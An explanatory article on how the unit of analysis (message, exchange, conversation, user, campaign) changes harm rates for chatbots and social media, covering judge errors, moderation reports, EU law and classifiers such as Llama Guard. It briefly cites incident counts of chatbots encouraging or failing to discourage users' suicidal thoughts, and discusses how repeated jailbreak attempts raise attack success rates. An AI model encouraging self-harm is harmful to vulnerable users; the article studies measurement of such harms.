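# Choosing the unit of analysis for harm: message, conversation, user or campaign

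## What a unit of analysis is and how it changes a harm rate

A unit of analysis is the kind of thing that a study makes claims about, such as a person, a household or a country. In measurements of harm from AI systems and online platforms, it is the thing that gets labelled harmful or harmless and counts as one in the resulting rate. A chatbot company may publish the share of messages that break its rules, the share of users who seem to be in distress, or the number of accounts it has banned. Security researchers publish the rate at which attacks on a model succeed. Each figure depends on a choice of what to count, and a different choice can give a very different percentage for the same events.

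Chatbot logs allow at least six units of analysis. A message is one piece of text that a user or a model sends. An exchange is a model's reply judged together with the prompt and earlier context it answers. Many replies are unclear without that context. For example, "yes, double it" could refer to a cake recipe or a dose of a sedative. A conversation is all the messages in one chat session. An account is the identity that a service can see, while a user is the person behind it. One person may have several accounts, and a family may share one. A campaign is coordinated activity by one or more people toward one goal, and it can run across conversations, accounts and competing services.

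### Four choices behind one number

Whoever designs a harm measurement chooses how much the judge sees, what gets the label, what goes into the denominator, and what the service then acts on. Each of these can use a different unit. The judge, which decides whether a unit counts as harmful, can be a human reviewer, a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories), or a general language model with written instructions.

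Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, built 25 automatic classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking companionship or the chatbot using a pet name. In the basic design, a language model reads a snippet of dialogue but is instructed to label only the last message. If any message triggers a classifier, the whole conversation is marked, and a user's score is the share of their conversations that are marked. The design therefore involves four units: the snippet the model reads, the message it labels, the conversation that is marked and the user who is scored. For live traffic, the model instead read each conversation as a whole. Phang and colleagues note that the any-message rule can bias long conversations toward false positives, which are harmless units that the model wrongly flags.

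The self-harm case study in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) is unusually explicit about its denominator, which is conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations per calendar year AI systems encourage those thoughts or fail to discourage them. Dividing by all conversations, including those about cooking or code, would lower the rate, probably by a lot, without making anyone safer. Although the question is about conversations, the case study had to use incident reports. A search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, found 12 full matches for 2025, but the assessed number of harms in those 12 ranged from 10,014 to 110,025. Some entries concern a single death or lawsuit, and others are composite accounts of how chatbots tend to respond.

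A service can withhold a reply, close a conversation, ban an account or report a person to the police, and it can base any of these actions on a label made for a different unit. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) use detectors that label single chatbot replies for eight behaviours, including claiming to have emotions and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. They argue that psychological harm may build up over many conversations and depends on the person, and that a single reply shows neither the build-up nor the person. They therefore treat a detection as a fact about the model and caution against using it to judge a particular user or conversation. If a service ignores such a warning, its error rate on people can be very different from the error rate measured on messages.

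### One log, several rates

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, each of whom has 10 conversations of 10 messages. Forty of the messages are harmful. They are spread across 20 conversations, with two in each, and those conversations belong to five users. Four of these users work together, and the fifth acts alone.

| Unit | Total in the log | Harmful | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | 100,000 | 40 | 0.04% |
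| Conversation | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| User | 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Actor (a group or a lone individual) | unknown | 2 | none |

One message in 2,500 and one user in 200 are both accurate rates, so the company's press office could truthfully cite the first and a critic the second. The last row gives only a count because nobody knows how many harmless groups the other 995 users form. It is also the only row that shows the coordination. A reviewer who checks the users one by one finds five offenders and has no reason to connect the four who were coordinating.

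The rate also changes when the unit is an exchange or an account. Half the messages are replies, so there are 50,000 exchanges. If all forty harmful messages are replies, 0.08% of exchanges are harmful. If they are twenty prompts and the replies to them, the rate is 0.04%. And if the lone user had spread his harmful conversations over three accounts, seven of 1,002 accounts would be harmful, or 0.7%, although the same five people would be behind them.

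The message rate alone only loosely limits the rates in the other rows. Forty harmful messages could make up the whole of four conversations or appear one each in forty, so the conversation rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.4%. They could come from one user or from forty, so the user rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 4%. Narrowing the denominator changes the rate even more. If only 100 of the conversations concerned weapons, and all 20 harmful ones were among them, 20% of conversations about weapons would be harmful.

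The same kind of shift appears in real logs, though it is usually milder. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, looked for hostile, coercive or toxic user messages in 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out and compare models. At least one of their two detectors flagged 4.96% of user messages and 6.82% of conversations. They could not compute a rate for users because the released data have no user identifiers.

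### What repetition does to a small probability

Any rule of the form "flag the larger unit if anything inside it triggers" has simple mathematics behind it. Let p be the probability that something happens on one try. The probability that it fails to happen is then 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the probability that it never happens in n tries is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. What remains is the probability that it happens at least once:

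1 − (1 − p)^n

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 attempts and about 98% over 400, even though the attack itself has not improved. Published attack success rates often count goals achieved within some number of attempts, so that number can affect the rate as much as the quality of the attack does.

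The same formula creates a problem for the operator of a safety classifier. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages has a 1 − 0.999^1000 chance of at least one false flag, or about 63%. If one flag is enough for a warning or a ban, the service will eventually warn or ban most of its harmless heavy users. For the same reason, the any-message rule is more likely to wrongly flag long conversations than short ones.

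A single experiment can give different rates per attempt and per goal. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a judge that wrongly scores 1% of failed attacks as successes. If an attacker makes 50 attempts at each goal and all of them fail, the judge will still count about 39.5% of the goals as achieved.

All of this assumes independence and a fixed p, and neither holds exactly. Flags tend to cluster. In 705 conversations from a study of delusion-linked behaviour, Akpinar and colleagues found that a behaviour their detectors had just flagged appeared in the next reply 3.6 to 7.3 times as often as its overall rate would predict. Clustering puts the same number of flags into fewer conversations and fewer people. The classifier with the 0.1% error rate might misclassify messages that use the vocabulary of one profession. In the extreme case, it would flag every message from one harmless user in a thousand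 and no message from anyone else. Then 0.1% of harmless users would get a false flag instead of 63%, but those few could hardly use the service. The data from Zeng and colleagues allow a rough check. Their conversations contain 1.9 user messages on average, and with independent flags and equal lengths the formula would turn 4.96% of messages into about 9.3% of conversations. The actual 6.82% is well below that, partly because lengths vary and probably also because flags cluster.

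On the attacker's side, the formula can mislead because some goals are much easier than others. If one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the other ninety-nine never do, the average success rate is 1% per attempt, and after 90 attempts at each goal, still only 1% of goals have succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw the reverse in a real model, where some settings barely changed average success on a single try but sharply raised success over many tries, because they lifted the success rates of more prompts slightly above zero. Attempts also aren't independent when an attacker learns from failures. The formula is useful for seeing how fast small numbers grow, but it is a poor substitute for counting the larger unit directly.

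### Judges make mistakes, and base rates decide how much they matter

Recall is the share of truly harmful units that a judge catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless units that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged units that are truly harmful. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all units in the material that are harmful (in real traffic, this is the prevalence).

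Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% reviews the invented log. It catches 36 of the 40 harmful messages and also flags about 100 of the 99,960 harmless ones, so its precision is 26%. On a test set in which one message in ten is harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 99%. Developers often test on material rich in harmful examples because they need enough of them to measure anything, but precision on such a test is a poor estimate of precision in ordinary traffic.

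The unit also changes precision. Suppose errors are independent and one flag is enough to classify a whole conversation as harmful. The judge then catches all or nearly all of the 20 harmful conversations along with about 99 harmless ones, for a precision of 17%. If one flag is enough to classify a user as harmful, the judge catches all five harmful users and about 95 innocent ones, and precision drops to 5%. This low precision comes from acting on a single flag rather than from using the user as the unit. If the service waits for two flags before it acts on a user, the number of innocent users caught falls to about five, while the five harmful users, who sent an average of eight harmful messages each, are almost certainly still caught. Precision rises to roughly 50%. Looking at a user's whole record can therefore improve precision, provided that errors don't cluster on the same people.

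A judge's errors also distort the rate itself. The reported rate equals the judge's recall times the true rate, plus its false positive rate times the share of harmless units. For messages in the log, this gives about 0.136%, more than three times the true 0.04%. Errors can also distort comparisons between systems, though less obviously. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems truly give in to half of all attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The expected reported rates are 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge's errors are mostly false alarms on the first and mostly misses on the second.

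Correcting for false alarms can change a harm rate substantially. Counting only flags for hostility, coercion and harassment, Zeng and colleagues found a rate of 3.0% of user messages. After adjusting for measured precision, they estimated that 0.90% contained mistreatment actually aimed at the chatbot. Precision ranged from 82.4% for phrases typical of jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model give help that it is trained to refuse) to 1.3% for the pattern list meant to catch identity-based hate. The adjustment removes false alarms but does not add back cases the detectors missed. A hand check of 29 messages that neither detector had flagged found four missed cases. The sample is tiny, but unflagged messages make up about 95% of the data, so even a modest miss rate among them could mean that the detectors missed more cases than they caught.

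### Group rates and individuals

People are often tempted to read a rate for one unit as a fact about another. The ecological fallacy is one form of this mistake, in which someone infers facts about individuals from the rates of their groups. In the sociologist W. S. Robinson's classic case, recounted in *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, US states with more foreign-born residents had higher literacy, but foreign-born individuals were less likely to be literate than native-born ones.

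Zeng and colleagues found a similar reversal in the chatbot logs. Models that apologised more often received less hostility from their users, but within conversations, hostile messages were more common after an apology. They followed 3.16% of replies that contained an apology and 1.66% of those that did not, and the association held after controlling for refusals and conversation length. Zeng and colleagues suspect that politely trained models attract calmer users, and that an apology within a conversation often takes the place of a real fix. The data are observational and cannot confirm either explanation. Still, a developer who used the model averages to decide what a chatbot should say next would wrongly infer that apologies are followed by less hostility within a conversation.

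## Social media moderation: posts, views, accounts and networks

Social media companies had to choose units of analysis years before chatbot companies did, and the large ones now use several. They delete individual posts, estimate how often people see the violating posts that remain, suspend accounts after repeated offences, and remove networks of accounts that work together under false identities. Each practice has its own statistics, and one company can truthfully publish error rates that differ by a factor of about a hundred.

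### Posts and views

The post is the obvious unit for moderators because they have to decide whether to leave each one up or take it down. In the second quarter of 2026, TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the 42.2 billion videos that users published, or roughly 0.4%, according to allAfrica's *Kenya: TikTok Removes Over 750,000 Videos* (2026). It restored about 6.3 million after appeals. The removal rate is a poor measure of harm because it rises when detection improves or the company tightens a rule, as well as when users post worse material. It also leaves out violating videos that nobody caught.

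Even the error rate of removals depends on the denominator. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven on Facebook was a mistake. For an earlier quarter, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1% of all content that people produced. The two figures are compatible because Meta removed less than 1% of content, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). The first figure is more useful to someone whose post has just been removed, and the second to someone wondering whether their next post will stay up.

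Meta and YouTube count views to estimate harm to audiences. Meta's *Prevalence* page defines prevalence as the share of views that are of violating content, so a prevalence of 0.1% means about one view in a thousand. YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate. In a risk assessment required by EU law, Google (2025) explains the choice by comparing two videos removed within 24 hours, one after 100 views and the other after a million. A count of removals weights them equally, while a view-based measure gives the second 10,000 times the weight. In the first quarter of 2025, about 82% of the violating videos that YouTube removed had ten views or fewer, so a removal count mostly reflects videos that hardly anyone saw.

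Both companies have reviewers label a sample of views. As Facebook (2019) explained, a post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one. Rare violations require very large samples. For example, estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take a simple random sample of about 380,000 labelled views. For some types of violation, Meta therefore samples more heavily in places where they are more likely. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily version of this approach, in which machine learning guides the sampling and a language model labels the sample. Oversampling doesn't bias the estimate as long as each view is weighted in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so a view that is ten times as likely to be selected counts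 one-tenth as much.

Meta's report for the first half of 2026 gives these ranges:

| Share of views | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta credits the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and attributes the rise in violent content to real-world events. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube's rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024. Google's 2025 assessment put it at around 0.1%. That figure excludes spam and livestreams (unless they later became ordinary videos), so it doesn't cover all views of content that breaks the rules.

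Small changes in these rates can come from the measurement itself. The prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. YouTube notes in its log of reporting changes that its rate rose slightly after it tightened its gambling rules in 2025. If reviewers wrongly marked one in every thousand harmless views as harmful, a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as roughly 0.2%.

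View-based prevalence also assumes, as Meta openly states, that impact is proportional to the number of views. A threat that only its target reads counts as one view, and Meta's measure leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram. Prevalence also doesn't show who sees the posts. Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* explains that someone who sees the same post every morning for a week adds seven views but only one viewer. Suppose 100 people each see 100 posts a day, and 0.1% of those views are of posts that promote self-harm. That makes ten harmful views a day. Each person might see one such post every ten days, or one teenager might see all ten every day. Prevalence is the same in both cases, though the second seems far more dangerous.

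Critics of Facebook have pointed to its own researchers' estimate that the company acted on only about 3% to 5% of hate speech. The estimate comes from leaked documents cited by Engadget in *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. It is a share of all hate speech, whereas prevalence is a share of all views, so a low prevalence doesn't refute it. On a service as large as YouTube, even one view in a thousand is a very large number of views. The NZ Herald reported that YouTube withheld the total number of violating views when it first published its violative view rate.

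### Strikes against accounts

Deleting a post doesn't stop its author from posting another. YouTube gives a channel a warning for its first violation and a strike for the next. The first strike blocks new posts for a week, the second blocks them for two weeks, and a third within 90 days ends the channel. Severe abuse can end it immediately. Reviewers label individual videos, but the penalty applies to the account. When YouTube terminates a channel, it deletes the harmless videos too, and the violative view rate doesn't measure the harm of losing them.

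Some offences are also easier to see across an account's whole output. Under YouTube's hate speech policy, a creator who insults and abuses a group across several uploads can lose their channel. A reviewer who saw only one might judge it merely unpleasant.

Until 2025, YouTube's quarterly count of terminated channels could include the same channel more than once if it had several violations. YouTube now counts each channel once, so a drop in terminations after the change doesn't necessarily mean that fewer channels broke the rules. For fake accounts, Meta estimates the share of monthly active Facebook accounts that are fake instead of measuring views. It assumes that harm grows with the number of fake accounts, even if nobody sees what they post. That makes some sense for accounts that exist to inflate follower counts or wait for later use, but counting accounts would be a poor way to measure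 exposure to violent videos.

Outsiders sometimes use the channel as the unit so that they can track advertising income. Woods (2026), in *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, reports an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, that 100 English-language channels publishing what it classifies as hate speech will earn about $13.3 million from advertising in 2026. YouTube's share would be $6 million. Google's 2025 assessment rated the remaining risk from hate speech on YouTube as low. The two use different definitions of hate speech, but they also assess different things. A view rate would not show whether a channel with a tiny fraction of YouTube's views still provides its owner with a good living.

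### Networks whose posts break no rule

Companies also remove accounts whose posts would be acceptable if they came from someone else. Meta calls this offence coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which means that a group of accounts works together to influence public debate while misleading people about who runs them, usually with fake identities. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists two cases from April. In an investigation linked to Argentina, Google terminated 13 YouTube channels for sharing content that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election. In another, linked to Chile, it terminated 110 channels for content that criticised one candidate and supported another. A moderator who judged the videos one by one would probably leave them up, because any Colombian voter could post such opinions and the offence lies in the hidden connection between the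 channels.

The EU's code on disinformation takes a similar approach. Its Commitment 14, which YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026) reproduces, mostly lists behaviours, such as creating fake accounts, amplifying posts with bots and buying fake engagement. Platforms also had practical reasons to look at behaviour. A former Meta employee, writing in forumai's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, recalls that people evaded classifiers trained on words and images by misspelling slurs or changing their code words every week. The speed and pattern of resharing were much more reliable signals, and a misinformation classifier might make little use of a post's content.

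Looking at networks also lets a company act before many people have seen the content. Meta's reports for the first half of 2026 describe an Iranian operation aimed at English speakers. Fake personas, some posing as political scientists, produced material, and a second tier of accounts spread it. Meta removed the operation before it had built an authentic audience, so it had done very little harm as measured by views from real people. The case for removing it therefore rests on what its operators were trying to do.

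Network statistics are harder to interpret than post statistics. Google's two April cases can count as two campaigns or as 123 channels, and 110 channels with no followers may matter less than 13 popular ones. Nobody knows how many campaigns escape detection, so there is no rate to track over time. Volunteers who all paste the same slogan can also look coordinated, and a company that mistakes them for a campaign removes many people's accounts at once. Investigators therefore need evidence of deception as well as similarity, and outsiders can seldom check that evidence.

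### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, puts several of these units into law. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes a user's content, makes it less visible or suspends the user must give a clear and specific statement of reasons, whether it considers the content illegal or merely contrary to its own terms. The unit is one decision about one user. Deceptive high-volume commercial content (spam) is exempt, presumably because millions of individual explanations would mostly help spammers. Users can challenge a decision through the platform's own complaint system and, if that fails, through certified outside bodies under Article 21.

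Article 23 applies to accounts. After a warning, platforms must suspend for a reasonable period any user who frequently posts manifestly illegal content. According to the text in Prighter's *Article 23*, platforms must consider both the number of such items within a given time and their share of everything the user posted.

The number of illegal items an account posts and their share of its output can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a local news page republishes readers' contributions without much checking, and ten of its 2,000 posts in a month are manifestly illegal. A new account posts five items, of which four are manifestly illegal. Illegal items make up 0.5% of the news page's posts and 80% of the new account's. A platform that suspends anyone with five illegal items would suspend only the news page, while one with a 10% threshold would suspend only the new account. Either rule is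 also easy to evade when used alone, since a user can open more accounts to stay under an absolute limit or post harmless filler to stay under a percentage limit.

The Act gives no formula for weighing number against proportion, but requires a case-by-case assessment that also considers the gravity of the misuse and, where the platform can identify it, the user's intention. For the news page, a warning and better checks would probably be enough, unless the ten items were very serious. The new account seems to exist mainly to post illegal material, and four items may already justify suspension. YouTube's strike rule is simpler. It counts violations within 90 days, with no stated adjustment for how much a channel posts. Platforms seem to find Article 23 hard to satisfy. KPMG reviewed the audits for 2024–25 and named it among the articles behind the many negative opinions on content moderation.

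Article 34 makes the whole service the unit of analysis. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their design and use contribute to systemic risks, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors. In its assessment, Google rates each risk before any countermeasures, then its own preparedness, then the remaining risk. For YouTube content that promotes practices harmful to health, it rated the initial risk "critical" and its preparedness "effective" rather than "optimal". Such ratings can cover recommendation systems and other features that can't be seen in any single post, but they are much harder to check than a percentage. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found little substantive progress on elections and public debate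 in the second round of reports, published in November 2025.

Audits under the Act also face the problem of choosing a unit. In its reply to the auditors, Google (2025) complains that it complied with 94% of the audited obligations and still received a negative opinion for each service, because one failed obligation makes the whole opinion negative. This is the any-message rule from the previous section applied to a company. With 50 obligations and an independent 94% chance of passing each, a service would get a positive opinion less than 5% of the time. Google has a point that such a verdict barely distinguishes a good service from a bad one. However, the 94% figure understates serious failures, because it gives a missing document the same weight as a failure to protect children.

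It is unclear which parts of the Act apply to chatbots. Article 23 covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, but most chats are private, and the chatbot's replies come from the company's own model rather than from another user. Article 17 covers hosting services more broadly, but lawyers disagree about whether storing conversations makes a chatbot company a hosting service. Article 34 is more likely to apply. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for a very large search engine. Article 34 can also apply to a chatbot that is part of a platform it already covers. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding the chatbot Grok to its service. Methods from social media may be harder to apply to chatbots.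 As the former Meta employee points out, a conversation between one person and a chatbot has no resharing pattern to analyse, although companies can still look for coordination across accounts.

### Douek's argument and the replies

Articles 17 and 34 reflect different ideas of what moderation is. While the EU was still negotiating the Act, the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022) argued in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that regulation should focus on the decisions a company makes before any particular case arises, through structural and procedural rules. She wrote that most scholars and regulators instead pictured platforms writing rules as a legislature would and moderators applying them to one post after another as judges would. Douek calls this picture, which makes better user appeals seem the natural way to hold platforms accountable, "misleading and incomplete".

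Scale is one reason to agree with her. A five-minute human review of each of TikTok's 188.3 million removals in one quarter would take about 30,000 people working full time. Many of the most important choices also aren't decisions about individual posts. When a company lowers the score at which a classifier removes content, it misses fewer violations but makes more wrongful removals across millions of posts. An appeal can reverse a wrongful removal, but it can't show whether the threshold was sensible or whether the errors fall mainly on speakers of one dialect. Appeals are also a biased sample of mistakes, since they come from people who have the time and confidence to complain.

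Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, responded in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She thinks Douek makes the older scholarship look more naive than it was. She also objects that calling some things "systemic" and others not doesn't amount to systems thinking, which has to include "both the ocean and the wave". On that view, an individual appeal is part of the system.

I think appeals are also a matter of fairness, whatever they do for overall accuracy. A person who loses an account may lose an income, years of photographs and contact with friends. Being able to contest the decision offers that person a reason and a remedy, which a low average error rate does not.

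Douek's argument is strongest against relying on appeals alone, and it gives little reason to abolish them. Meta's experience in late 2025 shows why a platform needs both appeals and system-wide monitoring. A bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, although the company's rate of mistakes was otherwise steady. Finding the bug required monitoring the whole system, but each affected user still needed a way to get a post back. Account decisions have had less outside scrutiny. Meta's Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, did not take up the company's approach to disabling accounts until the second half of 2025.

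## Message classifiers: the OpenAI moderation endpoint and Llama Guard

Developers who build a chatbot into an app usually want a cheap automatic check on what users type and what the model replies. Many use a message classifier, which labels single messages. OpenAI runs one as a free online service, and Meta publishes another, Llama Guard, for developers to run themselves.

### What OpenAI's endpoint returns

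The moderation endpoint is an online address that receives text, an image or both from a developer's program. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide lists 13 categories, such as harassment, instructions for self-harm and graphic violence. For each category, the endpoint returns a yes-or-no flag and a score between 0 and 1 for the model's confidence that the content belongs in it. The endpoint also returns an overall flag, which is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful.

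The guide's example is a frame from a war film, which the endpoint flags with scores of 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The frame hurts nobody, so the share of content that the endpoint flags shows how often certain kinds of content appear, not how much of it causes harm.

The developer decides whether to hide the text, send it to a human reviewer, act against an account that keeps sending such material, or do nothing. OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions. Developers can ignore the flags and set their own thresholds on the scores, so two apps with identical traffic may report different rates. Because OpenAI keeps updating the underlying model, a rate based on such a threshold can also change even if users' behaviour doesn't.

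The unit of analysis is whatever the developer puts into the request, so a single chat message gets one label, and so would a whole conversation pasted into a single string. Developers who generate replies through OpenAI can request moderation at the same time and receive separate results for the input and the reply. A refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful material, so counting flagged replies as model failures will include some refusals.

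### What Llama Guard receives

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text. The current version, Llama Guard 4, is small enough to run on a single graphics processor. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, a developer must supply a list of hazard categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message from the user or the chatbot. Llama Guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories.

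Developers classify prompts and replies separately. They check a prompt without the chatbot's answer, but to check a reply they must include the prompt as context, so the verdict is effectively on the exchange. They can also include earlier messages, but the label still applies only to the last one. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice in its first reply and a cake recipe in its second, the correct verdict on the second is "safe". Some software removes the earlier conversation before Llama Guard can use it. For example, Mozilla.ai's documentation for *Llama Guard* describes an interface that accepts one prompt and at most one reply.

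According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, checking prompts stops unsafe requests early, while checking replies gives the chatbot a chance to answer a bad request safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, filtering prompts prevented more violations but also led to more refusals. Harmful prompts can far outnumber harmful replies. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 29,082 prompt–reply pairs assembled to train a classifier. About 65% of the prompts are harmful, but only 44% of the replies are. Nearly a third of the harmful prompts have a harmless reply, and 160 harmless prompts have a harmful one. These proportions reflect how the researchers built the dataset and can't be used to estimate those in real traffic.

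Error rates also vary a lot between test sets. On Meta's English test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. If errors were independent, a harmless user would have an even chance of at least one false flag after about six replies. Llama Guard 3 caught 65% and wrongly flagged 14% on Meta's test, but Li and colleagues measured 83% and 2% on theirs. Meta averaged its results over hazard categories, so its harmless examples were probably more borderline. Li and colleagues took some of their labels from a majority vote of three classifiers, including a version of Llama Guard, which may have improved Llama Guard 3's results. OpenAI's endpoint, another of the three, caught 53% of harmful replies on the same test, with almost no false alarms. A developer would need to test either product on the app's own traffic to know how often it will flag harmless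 users.

### How much text the classifier judges

Some products let developers set how many messages are checked at once. Inworld's *Moderation* service can check the last message, the last few, or all of them, and returns a single verdict. Changing that setting can turn a measure of the share of messages flagged into a measure of the share of conversations flagged. Inworld recommends checking only the last message in live chat because longer input takes more time.

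The "all" setting also has a length limit, because the classifier reads only about three kilobytes of text, or roughly 500 words. For longer conversations, the service keeps only the first message and the most recent turns, and it returns a normal verdict with no warning. A company could therefore publish a rate for conversations that the classifier had only partly read. Inworld also uses OpenAI's category names, but its "hate" flag is always false because its classifier can't distinguish that category. If an app switched from OpenAI to Inworld, its measured hate rate would fall to zero.

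Streaming moderators check a reply while the chatbot is still writing it. OpenAI's endpoint returns scores only after the full reply, so an app must either delay the text or let users read it unchecked. Li and colleagues trained a monitor that scores each token (a word or part of one) as it appears and stops the reply once the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset limit. The monitor read 18% of the reply on average and performed about as well as classifiers that read complete replies, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.95. A higher limit reduces false alarms but lets more harmful replies through.

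The service still counts replies, but it counts a stopped reply as harmful based on its opening. Nobody will know whether the rest would have been harmful. The word also seems a poor unit for labelling. Li and colleagues tried two ways of locating harmful words directly and found neither reasonable. They settled for having a language model label sentences and counting every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful.

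### Training data and the unit

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so what it learns to judge depends on what the labellers saw. The original *Llama Guard* (2023) treated classifying prompts and classifying replies as separate tasks. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the English training data for that version came from Llama models' replies to an existing set of prompts, while the data in other languages included single exchanges and longer conversations. Meta reused this data for version 4. Training a classifier to judge a user's whole history would require labelled examples of whole histories.

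*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) showed how training on comments rated in isolation affected Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity scorer. The researchers tested Perspective on 10,000 news comments that new raters had judged with the previous comment in view. Its errors were larger when the previous comment had changed the raters' opinion more. Adding that comment to Perspective's input reduced the errors on context-sensitive posts, but they remained high.

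For chatbots, the relevant context may be the setting as well as the conversation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* pairs each of 450 harmful-looking queries with one safe and one unsafe setting, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. It reports that the setting had a highly significant effect on their judgments. When people judge a query differently in the two settings, a label based on the query alone must be wrong in one of them.

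### Does earlier conversation change the label?

Researchers have tested this several times, with mixed results. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group read only the comment, and the other also read the discussion title and the previous comment. For a larger comparison, workers rated 10,000 comments without context and a different 10,000 with it. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had workers judge 8,018 tweets with the preceding thread, then had workers from the same pool judge the tweets alone about three months later.

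Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, asked separate groups to label 6,846 Reddit comments as hate, counter-hate (which opposes someone else's hate) or neutral. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared new ratings of 9,903 replies from the news comments of Xenos and colleagues with the original ratings.

| Material | Added context | Harmful without it | Harmful with it |
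|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Wikipedia comments (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | Title, previous comment | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Two sets of 10,000 Wikipedia comments (Pavlopoulos and colleagues) | Title, previous comment | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 8,018 tweets (Menini and colleagues) | Preceding thread | 18% | 10% |
| 9,903 news replies (Yue and Vance) | Previous comment | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 6,846 Reddit comments, hate only (Yu and colleagues) | Previous comment | about 25% | 28% |

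Seeing the context barely changed the share of Reddit comments that people labelled as hate, but the published figures imply that about 38% of labels changed, so the overall rate can hide most of the effect. Of the comments that people with context labelled counter-hate, people without it labelled only 26% as counter-hate and 19% as hate. A platform that judged each comment without context would therefore punish some people for objecting to hate.

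Similarly, only 13 of the 250 Wikipedia labels changed, or about 5%. But nine of the 16 comments that were toxic in context looked harmless alone, so a moderator without context would have missed more than half of them. These numbers are small, and any two groups of raters would probably have disagreed on some labels.

Context may reduce the share of tweets labelled abusive because friends swear at each other on Twitter. The association between profanity and an "abusive" label was 0.77 for isolated tweets and 0.39 for tweets in context. The share of abusive tweets fell by 42% when there was one earlier tweet and by 56% when there were six or more. However, Menini and colleagues could use only tweets that were still online, and abusive tweets were more likely to have disappeared, so the remaining ones may include an unusual amount of banter. On Wikipedia, where open abuse seems rarer, context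 may more often expose sarcasm.

The sixfold fall in the news comments is harder to interpret because the two sets of ratings came from different projects. Published accounts of its direction are also inconsistent. Xenos and colleagues described their fall as consistent with the 2020 Wikipedia study, which found a rise, and a later paper cited their result as a rise.

That later paper, *Quantifying the impact of context on the quality of manual hate speech annotation* (Ljubešić, Mozetič and Kralj Novak, 2022), has the best-controlled design. The same ten trained annotators labelled 10,759 YouTube comments in full threads and, two weeks later, in isolation, but nobody labelled the same comment in both rounds. Median agreement was 0.617 with context and 0.582 without, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators without context more often chose "not hate speech", especially for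 comments that incited violence. Context seems to make labels somewhat more consistent, but its effect on how often comments are labelled hate speech depends on the material.

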